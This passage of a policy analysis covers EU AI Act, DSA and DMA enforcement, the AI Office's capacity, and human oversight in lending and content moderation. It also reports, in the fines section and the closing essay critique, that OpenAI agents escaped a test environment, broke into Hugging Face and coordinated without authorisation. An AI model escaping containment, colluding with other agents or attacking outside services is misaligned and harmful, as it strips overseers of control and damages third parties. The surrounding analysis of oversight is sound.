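The precedent of competition law supports Kettemann and Müller's warning about staff better than it supports decentralisation. From 1962, companies had to notify the Commission of agreements they wanted it to exempt from the cartel ban, and they sent in tens of thousands. Few companies develop models with systemic risk, so the AI Office will not receive nearly as many files. It is more likely to struggle because each case requires rare technical skills and information that only the developer has. Handing cases to national authorities, as the EU did with competition law,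 would make that worse, since most of the 27 would struggle to hire even a handful of people who can evaluate such a model.

### Fines and the first months of enforcement

The three laws differ considerably in their maximum fines. The percentages are of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the higher of the two AI Act figures applies.

| Law and type of breach | Main supervisor | Maximum fine |
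|---|---|---|
| DSA | Commission for very large services, national coordinators for most others | 6% |
| DMA | Commission | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches |
| AI Act: prohibited practices | National authorities | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act: high-risk and transparency duties | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Commission (AI Office) | €15 million or 3% |

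A company with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of up to €3 billion if it neglects systemic risks on its platform, but only up to €1.5 billion if it neglects them in its model. The size of the possible harm does not seem to justify this difference.

Maximum fines are a poor guide to what companies end up paying. At the briefing in 2025, Kettemann remarked that fines are often reduced considerably on appeal, when the press has lost interest, and that many cases end in a negotiated settlement. He argued that the rules' effectiveness will only become clear once they are enforced. The Commission had just fined Meta €200 million under the DMA. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so the fine was little more than one per cent of the possible maximum.

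The AI Act gives the Commission escalating powers over general-purpose models. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

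Kettemann and Müller called the Commission's staffing almost notoriously thin, and the figures for the AI Office support this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. In late September the *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk's October newsletter. Graux and colleagues question the Office's independence as well as its capacity, because it is part of the Commission and has neither a legal personality nor a protected budget of its own.

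More staff would not solve every problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the same *New York Times* report, it is unclear how far the AI Office can act on this, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In an open letter to EU leaders, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, three civil society organisations point to another weakness, that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, for example on computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow up its requests for information with the stronger measures where necessary.

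### Researchers and civil society

Knowledge about systemic risks is spread across universities and civil society, and Kettemann and Müller want supervisors to collect it systematically. They do not expect authorities to acquire all the expertise they need by hiring. They welcome the advisory board at Germany's Federal Network Agency, which started work in 2024 and brings together academics, civil society and business, but they are aware that such bodies can remain weak. They think only Meta's Oversight Board has had much influence among the councils meant to oversee platforms' private rules, and they note that it too attracts regular criticism.

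Participation in their sense also requires data. Researchers used to depend on what platforms chose to share. Article 40 of the DSA now lets them apply for access free of charge. But the authority in the platform's home country makes the final decision, and Kettemann and Müller expect delays where that authority is small.

The AI Act has two bodies of its own for outside advice. The advisory forum, whose members come from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, advises the Commission and the member states. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for non-commercial interests and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata as co-chair for commercial interests. The scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office on general-purpose models. It can send the Office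 a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and can ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

The forum resembles the German advisory board that Kettemann and Müller praise. The panel has more influence on enforcement, but its members serve as experts and do not represent the people AI systems affect. The Commission selects the members of both the forum and the panel, and neither can make it act. Everyone else can take part through consultations, such as the current one on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which runs until 15 January 2027.

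The AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 40, so independent researchers have no right to data from a model's developer and depend on what the company publishes or sells access to. The DSA will fill part of this gap for ChatGPT from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect investigations like one by AlgorithmWatch, which is using Article 40 to find out whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers will still have no right to data on a model that reaches people only through smaller services or business software, however capable it is.

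## Case studies of human oversight in lending and content moderation

Supervisory authorities will see only a fraction of the decisions that companies make with AI. For the rest, the AI Act relies on people inside the companies to notice when a high-risk system goes wrong and overrule it. Kettemann's two case studies from 2025 are about people in this role at banks and online platforms.

### What providers and deployers must do

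The Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14, in the current version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

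The deployer has to find people to oversee the system who have the competence, training, authority and support listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

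A company cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. A provider can use human involvement only as evidence that the system does narrow or preparatory work and so qualifies for an exception.

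### Why a formal check can fail

Someone who approves whatever the screen recommends provides human oversight in name only. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain why the Act may not prevent this. Automation bias depends partly on the interface and instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, fatigue, training and accountability, which are largely up to the deployer. Yet the Act mentions the bias only in Article 14, among the provider's duties. If a bank gives its loan officers two minutes per application, even a well-designed on-screen warning will achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duties on training and support can be read to cover automation bias, although the Act does not mention it there.

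They also expect problems with enforcement. One wrong decision does not prove that the reviewer trusted the machine too much, because a bias shows only across many decisions. Authorities will probably have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as how many seconds each review took.

Often there is also no agreed right answer to judge decisions against. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider considers a selection unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The person overseeing the tool may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not require anyone to use the provider's figure.

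People also sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, and a provider anxious to prevent automation bias might encourage them to overrule good recommendations.

Data protection law already requires more than a formal human check. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, the European Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that companies can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR.

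### The lending study

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, examined how bank staff and software decide on consumer loans in Germany. The paper, which Kettemann co-wrote, is the first of four planned case studies in a HIIG project on the "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated decision process. After an initial literature search, the team held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit agencies, research and consumer organisations, and then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and people from SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin. The team used the results to map who and what influences decisions on loans of up to about one million euros.

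The software combines the bank's own data on the applicant with an external score, usually from SCHUFA, and displays a green, yellow or red light. Green means that front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red that they should reject it. If the light is yellow, a risk analyst reviews the application and can decide largely independently of the software.

Staff can also bypass the software. One adviser described a man who accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. He had enough money to live on until then but no income, so he did not fit any rating system. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling". They add it to nine roles that the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified for humans in automated decisions, such as correcting errors and bearing responsibility.

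The study finds seven human factors that affect how well oversight works. Several depend on how the bank treats its staff. An analyst whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on loan volume, and employees who fear punishment for mistakes may be less willing to go against the software's recommendation. The other factors are contact with applicants, freedom to decide, experience, and how well employees understand the software and their own role.

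The seven technical factors are the data, the interface, supervision of the system, its basic design, how it handles special cases, the complexity of the decisions and how the bank deals with errors. An online form with no free text field, for instance, leaves applicants nowhere to explain unusual circumstances. General conditions such as the law, the economy and the shortage of skilled workers also matter.

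Article 14 presupposes that overseers understand the system, but Züger and colleagues found that some front-line staff called the software AI, while managers explained that it only followed rules set by the bank's management. They recommend that banks appoint someone to oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved, and that banks tell customers more about the criteria. They also recommend two features of German lending for other fields: software that hands uncertain cases to a person, and staff who are allowed to make exceptions.

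The study does not show that human involvement improves lending decisions, because the team did not compare decisions made with and without it. They leave such comparisons to later research. Bank employees also have an interest in describing their judgement as indispensable. One interviewee admitted that experience can work against customers, as when a credit department turns down a business because another firm in the same sector once defaulted.

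*Second Opinions* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a reviewer adds. It uses data from the American lending platform LendingClub, where randomly selected borrowers had to undergo human verification. On average, the review left these borrowers paying significantly higher interest than others with identical credit profiles. The increases helped predict defaults beyond what the AI had predicted, so the reviewers evidently noticed something the algorithm had missed.

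It is also doubtful whether Articles 14 and 26 would cover the software in the German study. According to the recitals, the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's system is unlikely to count as AI either. *Crediting Humans* discusses data protection and consumer credit law, but not the AI Act. Its findings are still useful for assessing the Act, because staff who misjudge a rule-based program are unlikely to find a machine-learning model easier to understand.

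### The code for content moderation

*Strengthening Trust* (Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues, 2025), the project's code of conduct for content moderation, sets out ten principles for dividing decisions between software and human moderators. Kettemann is its first author, so it is better evidence of his own views than the lending study. He and his colleagues developed the code in several rounds with researchers, campaign groups, members of the German parliament, German platforms and the German branches of very large platforms.

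The code is voluntary and names no company that has signed it. The 16 experts thanked by name include Johann Laux and staff of HateAid, Amnesty International and the neighbourhood network nebenan.de, but none is listed as working for a very large platform. Leibniz-HBI's *New Code of Conduct for Human-Machine Decision-Making Processes in Content Moderation* reports that Kettemann presented the code to European supervisory authorities and the national DSA coordinators in November 2025.

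Enarsson (2025) finds in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that EU law in effect already requires platforms to combine automated and human moderation. But Stenzel and Kettemann (2026) argue in *Better Together* that the DSA fails to recognise how people and machines make decisions together, and propose a code of conduct to fill this gap.

The code's basic rule is that the more a platform delegates to software, the stronger its safeguards must be. Software may flag posts that could be criminal, such as threats of violence, but a person must make the final decision. A platform could presumably hide such a post until someone reviews it. Software must also pass posts to a person when they are hard to judge, for example because they contain irony, religious symbols or regional expressions, or touch on elections or war. Staff must be able to interrupt the system at any time.

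Much of the code concerns the moderators, who should receive training in human rights and cultural context, appropriate pay, and psychological support that is not limited by daily quotas. Blurred previews should protect them from distressing images. They should be able to flag the software's mistakes for developers to correct, and the company should remain responsible for making the system fair. Platforms should also publish error rates for different groups of users and a register of automated interventions.

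These demands are more specific than Article 26's "necessary support", but the code has no figures for staffing or acceptable error rates. The list of difficult posts covers a large share of political debate, which could mean millions of reviews on a big platform. Irony is on the list because software often misjudges it, but the software has to recognise irony before it can pass an ironic post to a human.

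Two of the code's references to the AI Act are also questionable. The code asks platforms to make training data public in accordance with Article 53, which only requires model providers to publish a summary. It cites Article 86, among other provisions, for explanations of moderation decisions, but that article applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which does not include content moderation.

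### A refused loan and a deleted post

Suppose a woman on parental leave applies online for an €8,000 loan to replace her boiler. The bank's machine-learning system recommends refusal because her income has fallen. Credit scoring is high-risk under the Act, so from December 2027 the loan officer must be able to understand the recommendation's limits, disregard it and approve the loan. If the bank allows only its head office to overrule a recommended refusal, it has to assign the oversight to someone there, because the loan officer lacks the authority to do so.

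The bank must tell the woman that it uses the system, and she can ask for an explanation of the system's role. But the AI Act does not entitle her to a new decision. Under the GDPR, she can contest the refusal and demand human intervention if the decision was fully automated. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles her to a review even if the credit assessment was only partly automated.

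Under the draft guidelines, a system that only assesses holiday loans is not high-risk, because a loan for a holiday is not an essential service. But a credit agency's AI system can be high-risk even when the bank makes the lending decision, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page.

Suppose the same woman shares a video of a protest and mockingly quotes an extremist slogan in the caption. The platform's software classifies the post as incitement and deletes it within seconds. The DSA allows this, but the platform must give her its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. She has at least six months to complain free of charge. Unless the platform is a small company, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on her complaint and bars the platform from deciding it solely by automated means. If the complaint is justified, the platform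 must restore the post.

Kettemann and colleagues take Article 20 of the DSA to require human review of every complaint. The wording is somewhat weaker, because it would allow staff to supervise a largely automated process without reading each complaint. The DSA also contains little about what reviewers need to judge a post well. Under the code, the woman could point out that she was mocking the slogan, and a moderator with suitable language skills and political knowledge would consider this.

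| | Refused loan | Deleted post |
|---|---|---|
| Where the law requires a person | Oversight of the scoring system while the bank uses it | Decision on the complaint |
| What that person must be able to do | Understand, disregard and override the recommendation; stop the system | Supervise the decision with appropriate qualifications |
| What the woman can demand | An explanation under the AI Act; a review under consumer credit law | Reasons for the deletion; a decision on her complaint that is not purely automated |

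The two laws thus require human involvement at different stages. If the woman never complains about the deleted post, a person may never look at it. With the loan, the AI Act regulates the first decision but mostly does not regulate how complaints are handled. According to the Commission's page, software that handles complaints about refused loans is not high-risk unless it reassesses the borrower's creditworthiness. The code would close the gap in moderation by involving people before the software deletes a difficult post.

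### The 2026 essay and the dispute over extreme risk

Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn, who heads science communication at HIIG, used both case studies in *Forget the “killing machine”*, a HIIG blog post from March 2026. They were responding to a cover story in the news magazine *Der Spiegel* that compared AI to the atomic bomb. The post does not discuss the AI Act.

Kettemann and Efferenn argue that AI systems have no intentions or interests of their own. In their view, people develop these systems and decide where to use them, so the important question is how institutions organise that use. They accuse *Der Spiegel* of mixing up very different technologies, including language models, drones and combat jets, and of evoking an artificial general intelligence that does not exist. The magazine quoted AI researchers and company heads on the probability that AI will destroy humanity, including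 Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Kettemann and Efferenn object that nobody can test such figures scientifically.

In their view, the image of a killing machine hides harms that already occur, such as discrimination by algorithms and decisions nobody can explain. It also distracts from practical work on military AI, including the talks on autonomous weapons that states have held under a UN convention since 2014.

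Based on the project's research, they recommend putting the right people in the right positions, with clear responsibilities and enough information, because adding more people to the process does not help by itself. The best automated systems are "humble", meaning that they pause and call in a human when there is too little data or the case is too complex. The yellow light in the lending study is a simple version of this.

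Their account of lending is less careful than *Crediting Humans*, the study they cite. They write that banks use models trained on hundreds of thousands of past credit decisions, but the study's interviewees described rule-based software. They also say the output is only a basis for a decision. That is no longer a safe assumption after the SCHUFA ruling, because a score can legally count as the decision if the bank relies on it heavily enough.

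The more serious objection concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Kettemann and Efferenn are right that people remain responsible for what they deploy, but an agent can pursue the goal it was given by means that nobody chose or foresaw. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together without authorisation in the previous month's attack on Hugging Face.

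Kettemann and Efferenn could reply, correctly, that this was a failure of institutions, since OpenAI built the test environment and decided how closely to monitor it. But the danger is no less real. A loan officer can reject a recommendation before it has any effect, while agents may take thousands of actions before anyone looks. These agents did not stop and ask, as a "humble" system would. Good institutions therefore have to plan for systems that fail to recognise their own limits or get around the restrictions on them. The essay's sharp contrast between responsibility and apocalypse makes this harder to see.

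The AI Act addresses loans and jobs through its high-risk rules and loss of control through its rules on systemic risk. The recitals expressly mention unintended problems of control over models. The rules for the most capable models apply earlier than Articles 14 and 26. The Commission justified the delay to the high-risk rules mainly by the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to comply, and fear of killing machines did not cause it.
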